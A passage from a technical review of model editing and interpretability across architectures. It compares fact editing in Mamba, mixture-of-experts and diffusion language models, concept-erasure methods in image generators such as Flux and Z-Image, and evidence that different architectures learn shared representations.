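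answer ≈ βJh + b

Here h is the subject's vector, J is the model's average derivative over five examples, β is a scaling factor and b is an offset. The formula gave the right answer for more than half of the facts in 10 of 26 relations in Mamba and 11 of 26 in Pythia. It did badly in both models on relations with many possible answers. Relations with few possible answers are easier to get right by chance, so the counts are only a rough sign of similarity.

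They attribute these similarities to predicting text from left to right. A model that reads in order cannot recognize "Michael Jordan" before the last token of the name, and from then on it can use stored facts about him. If this is right, any next-token predictor should recall facts at the end of the subject, whatever its layers contain.

### How much the layer matters

Even in transformers, tracing is a poor guide to which layer to edit. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared the tracing effect at each layer with the success of a ROME edit there, using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. At layer 6, the usual choice for this model, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success across layers, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

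Researchers mostly do not have to choose the layer carefully, despite the figure of 94.7 per cent. At every layer tested except the last, edits achieved on average more than 96 per cent of the possible rise in the new answer's probability, so the last layer probably accounts for most of the variation. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could hold a given fact, and that an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute.

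They tried other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, but tracing still added little. It helped most when they forced the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject, a task they had designed to resemble tracing, but it explained only 3 per cent more of the variation there. Their experiments cover short English prompts and two transformers of at most 6 billion parameters.

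Causal tracing was a better guide to which token to edit than to which layer. In GPT-2 XL, ROME worked best at the subject's last token. Edits at earlier or later tokens generalized worse or also changed the model's output for other subjects.

ROME therefore depends less on a specific mechanism than its instructions imply. It appears to need a matrix whose output reaches the residual stream, a token at which the model has read the subject, and enough later layers to use the result. Mamba has all three, so ROME's success there is less surprising, and it is weak evidence that Mamba stores facts in W.

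### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, the matrix to edit exists in many copies. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts in a layer and sends each token to 8 of them. The layer's output is

Σ gₙWₙkₙ

where gₙ is the router's weight for expert n, kₙ is that expert's key and Wₙ is its last matrix. An edit has to divide the change among the experts that the router selects. Like patching, it can also change which experts later layers select.

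Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MoEEdit*, adapted the memory view to this design. They solved for one expert's change at a time, because solving for all of them jointly would take too much computation. They also multiplied each change by a projection Pₙ that removes the directions used by a sample of facts they wanted to preserve. The table shows percentage results on CounterFact after 1,000 edits.

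| Model | Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | None | 13 | 15 | 84 |
| | UnKE, an earlier editor | 89 | 83 | 48 |
| | MoEEdit | 99 | 94 | 81 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | None | 12 | 15 | 85 |
| | Fine-tuning | 83 | 58 | 56 |
| | MoEEdit | 96 | 44 | 81 |

Fact editing thus works in a mixture-of-experts model after substantial changes to the method, though on GPT-OSS-20B most edits did not extend to rewordings. It is less clear how much of the redesign was necessary, because the comparison did not include a direct port of ROME. The projection did keep routing stable. Of the experts that Qwen's later layers selected before or after editing, 87 to 90 per cent were selected both times, compared with 73 to 74 per cent without the projection. This test did not measure the quality of the edits.

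### Diffusion language models

Masked diffusion models keep the transformer's MLPs but can read the whole sentence at once, so they offer a test of the left-to-right explanation. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) paired two of them with ordinary transformers of the same size and depth: LLaDA with Llama 3 8B, and Dream with Qwen2.5 7B. They edited facts with MEMIT, an extension of ROME that spreads many edits over several layers.

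Tracing pointed to the early-to-middle MLPs at the subject's last token in all four models, and edits to both diffusion models worked best at that token. Dream may have inherited this pattern, since its developers started from Qwen2.5's weights, but LLaDA's developers trained it from scratch. Left-to-right prediction therefore isn't necessary for this kind of localization. It may still make the localization sharper, because the effect was weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models.

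The location carried over, but many edits failed when the new answer was longer than one token. The table shows efficacy for 200 facts at each answer length, where an edit counted as successful only if the model generated the new answer.

| Tokens in new answer | Llama 3 | LLaDA | LLaDA, corrected | Qwen2.5 | Dream | Dream, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.92 | – | 1.00 | 0.97 | – |
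| 2 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.80 |

The cause is the way diffusion models fill in answers. The researchers had optimized the new value with the whole answer blank. For "Inter Miami", the model may fill in "Miami" first and then have to complete a partly filled answer, which the optimization never covered. Among the cases LLaDA got right with the whole answer blank, revealing one correct token made at least one of the others wrong in 33 to 53 per cent. The correction optimizes the value on partly filled answers as well, and keeps the same layers and update formula. The problem would have been hidden on CounterFact, since about 98 per cent of its new answers are a single token for LLaDA.

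Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) found in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* that the key itself contains different information. In a left-to-right model, the subject's position receives no information from the words that follow it, so the key for "Emmanuel Macron" contains nothing about "is the President of". In LLaDA, the first attention layer carries information from those words back to the subject. Restoring this attention layer alone recovered 24 per cent of the lost probability, restoring the MLPs of the next eight layers alone recovered 78 per cent, and restoring both recovered 94 per cent.

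Guo and colleagues therefore expected an edit fitted to one sentence to miss other wordings, so they fitted the key and value to many versions of the sentence, with parts of the relation masked. Success on rewordings rose from 54 to 68 per cent in LLaDA and from 72 to 99 per cent in Dream. But their measurements don't fully support the explanation. The factor α, which measures how strongly a prompt triggers the edit, was about 0.6 for rewordings in LLaDA with either method, so the gain probably came from a better value rather than a better match between keys.

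Editing "A is B" also barely helped with questions that start from B. LLaDA answered 22 per cent of these reversed questions correctly before an ordinary edit and 23 per cent after. Adding an edit in the reverse direction raised this to 42 per cent, and fitting both directions to many versions raised it to 63 per cent. ROME has the same limitation in GPT models, so the failure is not specific to diffusion models. LLaDA's results show that a model's ability to read in both directions is not enough to make an edit work in both.

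Yao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *TimeROME-DLM*, contradict Park and Jo. They found no concentration of effects in LLaDA's early MLPs, and ROME and MEMIT either damaged the model or did nothing. The tracing results may differ because Yao and colleagues averaged over only eight facts and restored one layer at a time, at one denoising step, whereas Park and Jo restored several neighbouring MLPs together. Guo and colleagues found that no single MLP in LLaDA recovers more than about 3 per cent, so restoring one at a time would miss the site. The failed edits are harder to explain, but the task may have contributed, since the model had to forget invented biographies and the usual replacement answer, "I don't know", is several tokens long.

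Yao and colleagues then switched from editing weights to a method that stores a vector for each subject. At every denoising step, the method adds a correction to the residual stream wherever the current activation resembles a stored vector. They report that the same configuration worked in five other diffusion models. Like ROME, the method uses a key to trigger a change, but it changes representations instead of weights.

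### Hybrid models

As of December 2026, no published work appears to have tested ROME or a similar editor on a hybrid language model. The closest experiments change information that the model has just read, not facts stored in its weights. *The Key Handoff* (2026) swapped two people's locations in the memory of the recurrent layers that follow the last attention layer, and the models' answers moved towards the swapped location in all four hybrids tested. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) kept either the attention cache or the recurrent state and reset the other. It reached a different view, concluding that the recurrent state does not serve as a memory that the model can look things up in.

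Neither result shows where a hybrid model stores facts. A researcher who wanted to edit Nemotron 3 Super would have to choose between the output matrices of its Mamba-2 layers, which resemble the best target for editing in Mamba, and its expert MLPs, where an edit could disturb the routing.

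## Why did edits to cross-attention fail on newer image generators?

Researchers can remove a concept from an early Stable Diffusion model by editing the cross-attention weights, which bring text into the image network. Many newer generators have no cross-attention layers, and similar edits to these models have often left the concept in place or damaged unrelated images. In models that use the same weights for text and images, fine-tuning those weights reduced the output to noise. Weight sharing explains this failure better than the other obvious explanation, that text vectors now change from layer to layer. Several methods from 2026 still use the basic idea behind the original edits, removing concepts from the new models by acting only on the text.

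### How text enters early Stable Diffusion models

Early Stable Diffusion models remove noise step by step with a U-Net, a network that shrinks an image's features and then enlarges them again. A separate text encoder, CLIP, turns the prompt into a sequence of vectors, one per token. The U-Net reads these through cross-attention layers, whose inputs Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Uni-AdaVD*, write as

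Q = W_Q z, K = W_K c, V = W_V c

Here z is an image vector and c is a text vector. The queries come from the image, and the keys and values come from the prompt. The keys therefore affect which words a part of the image draws on, and the values affect what it receives from those words.

The U-Net never updates the text vectors, so for a given prompt, c is the same in every cross-attention layer and at every denoising step. A researcher who wants to change the effect of "Van Gogh" therefore knows which vector will reach W_K and W_V, and these matrices process only text.

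### Unified Concept Editing

Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which Gandikota and colleagues published in 2024, changes these matrices with a formula instead of training. For each concept to remove, c₁, the researcher chooses a harmless replacement, c*. The researcher also collects vectors c₀ whose effect should stay the same. In the notation of Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, the new matrix W′ minimizes

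Σ |W′c₁ − Wc*|² + Σ |W′c₀ − Wc₀|²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

W′ = W (Σ c*c₁ᵀ + Σ c₀c₀ᵀ)(Σ c₁c₁ᵀ + Σ c₀c₀ᵀ)⁻¹

Like ROME, the edit makes a matrix return a new output for a chosen input.

Suppose that the vector for "Van Gogh" is c₁ = (1, 0), the vector for "Monet" is c₀ = (0, 1), and the vector for "painting" is c* = (0.5, 0.5). The researcher wants "Van Gogh" to act like "painting" and "Monet" to stay as it is. Let W be the 2×2 identity matrix. Because c₁ and c₀ are perpendicular and have length one, the matrix to invert is also the identity, so

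W′ = c*c₁ᵀ + c₀c₀ᵀ = [0.5 0; 0.5 1]

This maps "Van Gogh" to (0.5, 0.5) and leaves "Monet" at (0, 1), so the edit meets both requirements exactly. A vector that lies only partly along "Van Gogh", such as (0.6, 0.8), moves to (0.3, 1.1), a shift 60 per cent as large as the one for "Van Gogh".

UCE had limits even in the architecture it was designed for, because its formula gives only a compromise when there are many concepts to change or protect. Sun and colleagues used it to remove ten celebrities from Stable Diffusion v1.4 in 1.5 seconds. A face detector then recognized those celebrities in 2 per cent of images, down from 94, and other celebrities in 91 per cent, down from 98. After 100 celebrities were removed at once, the detector still recognized the removed celebrities in 59 per cent of images and the others in only 77 per cent.

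### Joint attention

Flux and Stable Diffusion v3 replace the U-Net with a transformer and cross-attention with joint attention. Joint attention puts text and image tokens into one sequence, where every token can attend to every other. Flux's earlier, dual-stream blocks still have separate query, key and value matrices for text and image tokens. Its later, single-stream blocks use the same matrices for both. *Z-Erase* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studies Z-Image and HunyuanImage-3.0, which share these matrices throughout.

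| Model | Text vectors inside the image network | Key and value weights for text |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | Fixed | Separate |
| Flux, dual-stream blocks | Updated by every block | Separate |
| Flux, single-stream blocks | Updated by every block | Shared with the image |
| Z-Image | Updated by every block | Shared with the image |

Joint attention makes UCE's formula harder to apply for two reasons. First, after one block, the vector for "Van Gogh" contains information from the noisy image, so it varies with the layer, the denoising step and the picture. The text encoder's output c is therefore the right input for the formula only where the text first enters the network. Second, where text and image share the value matrix W_V, an edit meant for a word also changes how the model processes the picture.

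### What happened when researchers moved the older methods

In *EraseAnything++*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ported UCE and several fine-tuning methods to Flux and tried to use them to remove nudity. They counted exposed body parts in images generated from 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate content. To check for side effects, they generated images from 10,000 ordinary captions and evaluated them using the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, and FID, which measures how far a set of images is from a reference set (lower is better).

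UCE removed more nudity than any other method tested, but it badly damaged ordinary images. Most of the fine-tuning methods left ordinary images mostly intact but removed little nudity. One version of ESD, which trains a model to steer away from a concept, reduced the nudity count only from 605 to 506.

Fan and colleagues built a replacement method that trains small additions, known as LoRA, to the text-side query and key matrices in Flux's dual-stream blocks. Training pushes the model's output away from the concept being removed, reduces other tokens' attention to the concept's word, and penalizes changes to unrelated images. When these aims conflict, an algorithm adjusts the balance between removing the concept and preserving everything else.

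On Z-Image, Jiang and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning of the shared matrices turned the output into noise. This happened with different combinations of query, key and value matrices, and even when they changed only one layer. Fine-tuning the feed-forward layers, which correspond to the MLPs that researchers edit to change facts in language models, had almost no effect on the concept.

Their remedy applies the weight change ΔW only to text tokens. If H_image and H_text hold the vectors for the two kinds of token as rows, the layer computes

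H′_image = H_image W, H′_text = H_text (W + ΔW)

With this restriction, the older methods ran without collapse. *Z-Erase* also adds training objectives much like those of *EraseAnything++*, and the two papers share several authors. The table shows results for erasing nudity. MACE is an older method that combines a formula for cross-attention with fine-tuning.

| Model | Method | Nudity detections | FID | CLIP score |
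|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux | None | 605 | 21.32 | 30.87 |
| | UCE | 173 | 30.71 | 24.56 |
| | EraseAnything++ | 182 | 21.67 | 30.35 |
| Z-Image Turbo | None | 649 | 26.33 | 31.47 |
| | UCE, text tokens only | 157 | 38.38 | 21.66 |
| | MACE, text tokens only | 199 | 28.75 | 30.48 |
| | Z-Erase | 161 | 26.46 | 31.25 |

MACE's result shows that a method built around cross-attention can work in a single-stream model after one structural change. The rest of the redesign mainly improved image quality, but it also sacrificed much of the speed that made UCE attractive, because *Z-Erase* takes about 35 minutes of training per concept.

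In video generators, a removed concept can also return through the attention that links frames. When Fan and colleagues trained the generator Open-Sora to remove nudity from only the first frame, nudity reappeared in 24 per cent of the videos that had started clean. Extending the training to the whole clip lowered this to 7 per cent.

### Are changing text vectors to blame?

One possible explanation is that the edit no longer has a fixed input. UCE computes W′ for a particular vector c₁, but in Flux a different vector arrives at each block. The worked example suggests that this would weaken an edit gradually, since an updated text vector that kept 60 per cent of its component along c₁ would still receive 60 per cent of the change. Updates would also move the protected vectors c₀ away from the values that the formula protects. If this explanation is right, we should therefore see damage to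 other images as well as weaker removal.

The collapse in Z-Image seems to come from the shared weights rather than from text vectors changing between blocks. The vectors change whether or not the researchers restrict the edit to text tokens, but only the unrestricted edit produced noise. The evidence would be stronger if Jiang and colleagues had measured the collapse across many prompts, instead of showing it in sample images, and had tried smaller training steps.

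An experiment on Flux by Zhou and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They removed the direction for the cartoon dog Snoopy from different sets of vectors while the model generated images, then measured how well the images matched "Snoopy" and how much pictures of other animals had changed.

| Vectors changed | CLIP score for Snoopy | FID for dogs | FID for cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.08 | – | – |
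| Text keys | 27.14 | 23.48 | 26.69 |
| Text values | 20.10 | 9.25 | 16.43 |
| Text keys and values | 19.95 | 78.22 | 88.35 |
| Image values | 23.92 | 161.63 | 203.95 |

Changing the text values removed Snoopy with the least damage, while changing the image values badly damaged pictures of dogs and cats. When text and images share a value matrix, editing it changes both sets of values.

Shared weights cannot explain why edits also work less well in models where text keeps its own matrices. Changing text vectors may contribute there, but so may the different text encoder. Flux uses T5, in which every token can draw on every other, whereas a token in CLIP draws only on itself and earlier tokens. Zhou and colleagues found that setting the values of a prompt's content words to zero removed Snoopy from Stable Diffusion v1.4. In Flux, doing this to either the content tokens or the end-of-text tokens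 did not reliably remove the concept, because T5 had already spread its meaning across the sequence before the image network received it. Fan and colleagues found that the words closest to "nude" among T5's vectors were "lean", "deer" and "girl", which makes it hard to choose related words to protect or remove.

Switti-AR builds an image scale by scale instead of removing noise, but it still receives fixed text vectors through cross-attention. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, UCE removed 86 per cent of nudity detections in Stable Diffusion v1.4 and 65 per cent in Flux, but only 44 per cent in Switti-AR. So an edit can lose much of its effect in a new model that keeps both cross-attention and a fixed input. The Switti-AR percentage is less reliable, though, because the model produced only 86 detections before the edit.

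The edit's performance also depends on who moved it. Three teams tried UCE on Flux:

- Fan and colleagues found strong removal of nudity and a fall of 6.3 points in the CLIP score on ordinary captions.
- In the version used by Zhou and colleagues, the CLIP score fell by only 0.7 points. Nudity detections fell by 65 per cent, but the score for Snoopy dropped only from 28.08 to 25.97, and the score for Van Gogh's style from 24.51 to 24.11.
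- Sun and colleagues saw almost no change in the CLIP score, but the share of images flagged for nudity fell only from 44 to 30 per cent.

The teams may have edited different layers or used different edit strengths. "UCE fails on Flux" can also mean either that the edit ruins other images or that it barely removes the concept, and the two failures may have different causes. To test directly whether the changing text vectors cause these failures, researchers could hold the vectors fixed inside Flux and repeat the same edit.

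### Removing a direction from the text values

*Uni-AdaVD* keeps the idea of intervening where text enters the image but leaves the weights alone. It computes a value vector v̂ for the unwanted concept and subtracts the part of each text token's value v that points along it:

v′ = v − δ (v̂·v / v̂·v̂) v̂

If δ = 1, this removes the direction completely. The method makes δ larger when v and v̂ are more similar, with a separate threshold for each layer:

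δ = s / (1 + exp(−p(cos(v̂, v) − ε)))

Here s sets the maximum strength, p sets how sharply δ rises, and ε is the layer's threshold. The formula works on the value the model has just computed, so v can change from step to step.

AdaVD, an earlier version of *Uni-AdaVD*, was designed for U-Nets. On Flux, it reduced nudity detections only from 460 to 291, while *Uni-AdaVD* reduced them to 146 and UCE to 162. No single T5 token represents a concept well, so Zhou and colleagues had to build v̂ by averaging over all the meaningful tokens instead. Using the same threshold for every layer also gave worse results. The score for Snoopy fell only to 24.99 instead of 20.10, and FID for dogs was 34.56 instead of 9.25.

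On Flux, *Uni-AdaVD* was slightly better than UCE at removing nudity and much better at removing specific characters. When UCE was used to remove Snoopy, he was still fairly recognizable, and the FID for dogs was 24.61. *Uni-AdaVD* made Snoopy less recognizable and had a lower FID for dogs.

The best evidence that this approach does not depend on cross-attention comes from video generators. *Uni-AdaVD* lowered the rate of unsafe videos, averaged over five kinds of unsafe content, from 49 to 16 per cent in both ZeroScopeT2V, which has cross-attention, and CogVideoX, which has joint attention.

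The method still depends on some details of the architecture. In Flux, Zhou and colleagues applied it only in the dual-stream blocks, because text and image representations mix too tightly in the later single-stream blocks. Z-Image has only single-stream blocks, so anyone using the method there would have to intervene in those. The success of the text-only restriction in *Z-Erase* suggests this might work.

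A word affects the image only if image tokens attend to it and its value carries the concept. Changing the values can therefore work, and so can *EraseAnything++*, which trains queries and keys and leaves the values unchanged. Fan and colleagues could remove a concept from Flux by setting all attention to its word to zero, although this did not block a misspelled version of the word. Training can redirect attention in this way, whereas subtracting one direction from the keys may leave much of the attention in place.

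### Rotating the weights

Sun and colleagues kept UCE's approach of editing weights with a formula but replaced its unrestricted change with a rotation. They multiply W by a matrix P that satisfies PᵀP = I, and in the simplest version they minimize

Σ |PWc₁ − Wc*|² + Σ |PWc₀ − Wc₀|²

This is the Procrustes problem that researchers solve to align two models' activations, with the same kind of solution:

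M = W(Σ c*c₁ᵀ + Σ c₀c₀ᵀ)Wᵀ = USVᵀ, P = UVᵀ

The researchers chose rotations after a small experiment on pictures of cats in Stable Diffusion. Halving the key and value weights hardly changed the cat. Rotating a whole layer's weights together changed what the picture showed, while rotating each column of the matrix separately ruined the picture's quality. They inferred that the weights' directions represent concepts and that the model works well only if the angles between the columns stay the same. They tested only one concept, which is a narrow basis for such a general claim.

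A rotation is more constrained than a UCE edit. In the Van Gogh example, the best P turns both vectors by about 18 degrees. "Van Gogh" moves to (0.95, 0.32), less than halfway to the direction of "painting", and "Monet" moves to (−0.32, 0.95) although it should have stayed still. A rotation cannot do better here because the two names start out perpendicular and a rotation keeps them that way. The final method therefore no longer requires each concept to match its replacement. It turns the removed concepts away from directions outside the space spanned by the replacements, and it gives extra weight to preserving text from ordinary captions.

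The table shows the percentage of images flagged for nudity before and after each edit. The figures for rotation exclude an optional step that makes the removal harder to circumvent.

| Model | Unedited | UCE | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 52 | 24 | 11 |
| Flux | 44 | 30 | 23 |

On Flux, the rotation barely changed the CLIP score on ordinary captions (25.55 against 25.64), and its FID was 26.29, compared with 30.41 for UCE. The rotation did better than UCE in both models, and both methods were weaker on Flux. It therefore seems to be a better edit in general rather than a fix specific to joint attention.

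Moving the edits to different layers made both possible on Flux. Sun and colleagues followed UCE's public code and edited what they call specific embedding layers. If these layers are the ones that first bring the encoder's output into the transformer, their input is still fixed and the original formula applies unchanged.

### Steering the same models

Steering vectors should have an advantage in Flux, because each block adds its output to running text and image vectors, much as in a language model. SHIFT uses this structure by steering Flux's intermediate activations. But a steering method can still depend on a particular component. CASteer adds its vectors to the outputs of cross-attention layers, so a researcher who wanted to use it on Flux would have to choose a new place to add them.

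Zhou and colleagues include SAFREE in their comparisons. It moves a prompt's text vectors away from unsafe directions before the vectors reach the image network, and it also adjusts the denoising. The table shows the percentage of nudity detections that each method removed.

| Method | What it changes | Stable Diffusion v1.4 | Flux | Stable Diffusion v3 | Switti-AR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Weights, by training | 80 | 18 | 45 | – |
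| UCE | Weights, by formula | 86 | 65 | 63 | 44 |
| SAFREE | Text vectors | 86 | 64 | 77 | 37 |
| AdaVD | Text values | 77 | 37 | 79 | 30 |
| Uni-AdaVD | Text values | 94 | 68 | 83 | 64 |

The advantage that representation-level methods have in language models is much less clear in image generators. On Stable Diffusion v3, SAFREE and AdaVD, which use directions, kept more of their effect than UCE, which edits weights. On Flux, SAFREE only matched UCE and AdaVD did much worse, and on Switti-AR both did worse than UCE. SAFREE also damaged ordinary images on Flux slightly more than UCE did, with an FID of 29.42 against 26.96.

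These percentages concern only one concept. The researchers who adapted the older methods were also promoting their own, so they had less reason to tune UCE or SAFREE carefully for each new model.

### Where a concept is located

Even among models with U-Nets, concepts are not always in the same place. In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu and colleagues (2024) report that causal tracing had pointed to the first layer of the text encoder in early Stable Diffusion models, but found no such location in the newer SD-XL and DeepFloyd. By intervening directly on cross-attention layers, they could still find a small set of layers that controlled a given style, object or fact, so the procedure carried over better than the location did.

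In single-stream models, searching for the layers that handle a concept has worked for only some concepts. Jiang and colleagues tested a method by Zarei and colleagues (2025), which ranks layers by how strongly they attend to the concept's word and blanks out the text in the highest-ranked ones. On Z-Image, it lowered the CLIP-based score for removed objects, such as churches and pizzas, from 24.7 to 17.5, the largest drop of any method tested. For artistic styles, it lowered the score only from 33.6 to 31.2, whereas *Z-Erase* lowered it to 26.1. Zarei and colleagues' method also left 356 of 649 nudity detections and raised FID, where lower is better, from 26.33 to 32.65. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a layer that responds to nudity may also produce skin and anatomy in general.

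The timing of an edit also matters. In Flux, *Uni-AdaVD* could remove Snoopy by acting only during the first 6 of 30 denoising steps, but not reliably if it started later, because the picture's content was largely fixed by then.

In Z-Image, fine-tuning only the layer that attended most to the concept still ruined the picture, but restricting the change to text tokens prevented the collapse. Similarly, the choice of token matters more than the exact layer when editing facts in language models.

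## Do different architectures learn the same representations?

Directions may carry over between architectures because different networks learn much the same representations. Good evidence for this comes from one pair of small models, a transformer and a Mamba trained on the same text. Their features match almost as well as those of two transformers that differ only in their random seed. For large models, nearly all the evidence comes from transformers, and researchers disagree about how much similarity the usual measures detect.

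Shared representations would explain why a direction from one model can work in another after a rotation. That result is more surprising than being able to recompute a probe or steering vector in the new model, which doesn't require shared representations.

### The platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that as neural networks grow and learn from more data, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if the networks differ in architecture, training objective or type of data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the outside world only from shadows on a wall. In this analogy, images and text are two sets of shadows of the same world.

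Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect different models to converge on similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to reach the best representation, and deep networks tend to settle on simple solutions. None of these reasons depends on attention, so they should apply to Mamba too. Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that models may resemble each other partly because researchers prefer similar designs, including ones that suit the available chips.

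For one idealized kind of learner, they derive the convergence mathematically. The learner has to tell pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. In the best solution, the dot product of two representations is

f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + c

where c is a constant and the logarithm measures how much more often a and b occur together than chance would predict. If every event in the world corresponded to exactly one image and one caption, images and captions would have the same co-occurrence probabilities. An image model and a text model would then have the same dot products, apart from the constant.

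The argument fails when observations lose information or contain randomness. For example, a caption can't fully convey a solar eclipse, and a picture can't easily express a belief in free speech. Two language models trained on the same text avoid this problem, but the argument still doesn't cover them because they learn by predicting tokens instead of comparing pairs.

### How researchers measure similarity

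Two models' coordinates don't correspond, so researchers don't compare them directly. They run both models on the same n inputs, measure how similarly each model represents each pair of inputs, and compare those similarities between the models.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares all these similarities at once. With the centred activations of the two models as the columns of X_A and X_B,

CKA = ‖X_B X_Aᵀ‖² / (‖X_A X_Aᵀ‖ ‖X_B X_Bᵀ‖)

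where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two models' similarities are proportional, and rotating either model's activations leaves it unchanged.

The mutual nearest-neighbour score compares only each input's nearest neighbours. For each of n inputs, researchers list the k nearest neighbours in each model and calculate the share that appears in both lists. They then average this share over all inputs. Unrelated models score about k/n.

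Suppose that each model represents a word by a single number:

| | cat | dog | car | van |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Model B | −1 | −2 | 1 | 2 |

Each word has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the score for k = 1 is 1. For k = 2 it falls to 0.75, because the second-nearest word to both "car" and "van" is "dog" in model A and "cat" in model B. CKA is 9²/(10 × 10) = 0.81. The same two models can look identical or only similar, depending on the measure.

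Huh and colleagues used nearest neighbours to compare 78 vision models with varied architectures, objectives and training data. Models that did well on more tasks were more similar to each other. They then compared language models with vision models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, using the 10 nearest neighbours of each item. Better language models agreed more with the vision models, but the score reached only 0.16, compared with about 0.01 for unrelated models. They leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong or weak alignment.

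### Matching features between Pythia and Mamba

Wang and colleagues, who traced Mamba's induction circuit, also compared the features of Mamba-130M with those of Pythia-160M, a transformer. The models share a tokenizer and a training dataset, so the comparison isolates the effect of architecture fairly well.

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features after every layer of both models. They ran the models on a million tokens of web text and recorded when each feature was active. For each Pythia feature i, they found the Mamba feature j whose activity p and m correlated best:

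ρ(i) = max over j of corr(pᵢ, mⱼ)

The table compares the average with three other matches.

| Compared with Pythia | Mean best correlation |
|---|---|
| The same Pythia, with retrained autoencoders | 0.81 |
| Pythia trained from another random seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |
| Mamba, using individual neurons instead of features | Near 0 |

The baseline for Mamba's score should be the score for a retrained Pythia. Even two runs of the same autoencoder recipe on one model find somewhat different features, so they score 0.81 rather than a perfect 1. Training Pythia again also changes its starting weights and the order of its training data, which lowers the score to 0.76. Mamba differs from Pythia in all these ways and in its architecture, and it scores 0.74, so the architecture appears to account for only 0.02 of the drop. For more than 60 per cent of Pythia's features, the best match in Mamba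 was about as good as the best match in the retrained Pythia.

Changing the architecture may reduce feature similarity slightly more than measured. Mamba has 24 layers to Pythia's 12, so each Pythia feature had about 590,000 possible matches in Mamba but only 295,000 in the reseeded Pythia, which may have raised Mamba's score.

The result for neurons fits the wider contrast between directions and components. In Mamba, Wang and colleagues used the activations after the SiLU function in place of MLP neurons. But neurons can fail to correspond even between models with the same architecture. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work that found that only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons were universal across transformers trained from different seeds.

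The features that matched best, with correlations near 1, usually responded to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a suffix. More complex features, which respond to a theme across varied contexts, mostly had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Those with correlations below about 0.2 were mostly uninterpretable. Wang and colleagues checked this pattern by having GPT-4o rate how complex each feature was.

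Matches between single-token features are weak evidence of convergence, because any network that reads the same tokens has to represent which token it has just read. An untrained network with the same tokenizer would therefore be another useful baseline. Truthfulness and refusal matter more for safety and are probably among the complex features. Complex features matched less well between Pythia and Mamba, but they also matched less well between Pythia and its reseeded copy, so their lower scores are not specific to Mamba.

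Matching features also appeared at similar relative depths. For example, a feature in layer 4 of Pythia's 12 layers most likely matched one around layer 8 of Mamba's 24. Wang and colleagues report that repeating the comparison with RWKV supported their conclusions.

### Do shared directions have the same effects?

Two features can be active on the same text and still affect the output differently. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, therefore compared directions by their effects. They used the Jacobian lens, the tool that Wang and Reid applied to Mamba, to give each word y a direction at each layer:

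v(y) = Jᵀ g(y)

Here g(y) is the vector that the model's last step uses to score the word, and J is the lens's average derivative at that layer. v(y) is the direction that most increases the model's tendency to produce the word.

The researchers computed these directions for 1,456 words in 23 language models from five families. They compared 207 pairs of models from different families, using a version of CKA that corrects for chance.

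| Directions compared | Mean CKA |
|---|---|
| First layer | 0.50 |
| Late layer (87 per cent of the way through) | 0.78 |
| Output vectors g(y) alone | 0.64 |
| Late layer, with random weights in every layer but trained output vectors | 0.57 |
| Late layer, after removing the effect of word co-occurrence | 0.72 |
| Shuffled words | 0.002 |

The output vectors alone already agree quite well, and residual connections pass them back even through untrained layers. But the comparison with random weights shows that the trained layers add agreement of their own. The late-layer score is about the same as that for ordinary activations (0.76).

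Murphy and Brostow then fitted a rotation between two models on 6,000 words and used it to transfer the directions of 300 other words. Steering a model towards "dog" should also make "puppy" more likely than "carburettor". They measured these side effects on 2,499 words and compared them with those of the receiving model's own vector. In late layers, the correlation was 0.72 for the rotation and 0.78 for an unrestricted linear map, so the rotation scored 92 per cent as high. The correlations don't measure the strength of the steering, but the rotated vectors also raised the target word's probability about as much as the receiving model's own vectors did.

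Sadeghi and Becker had tested a rotation only on probes, so this is new evidence for steering vectors. Murphy and Brostow also transferred vectors for seven personality traits, which are more complex than single words, between four chat models. They used a rotation fitted on the activations of isolated words. On average, the transferred vectors had 57 per cent of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors.

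Rotations also carried words from language models into models that process images:

- Qwen3-VL answers questions about pictures. When the researchers added a vector for a new object to one half of a picture, the model reported that object in that half alone in 92 per cent of tests.
- SDXL generates pictures. It drew the new object in 55 per cent of images, compared with 66 per cent for a free linear map and 89 per cent for SDXL's own vector.
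- Image classifiers that had never trained on text became more likely to choose the intended class, but the effect was only 23 per cent as large as that of their own vectors. About two-thirds of the effect also reached closely related classes.

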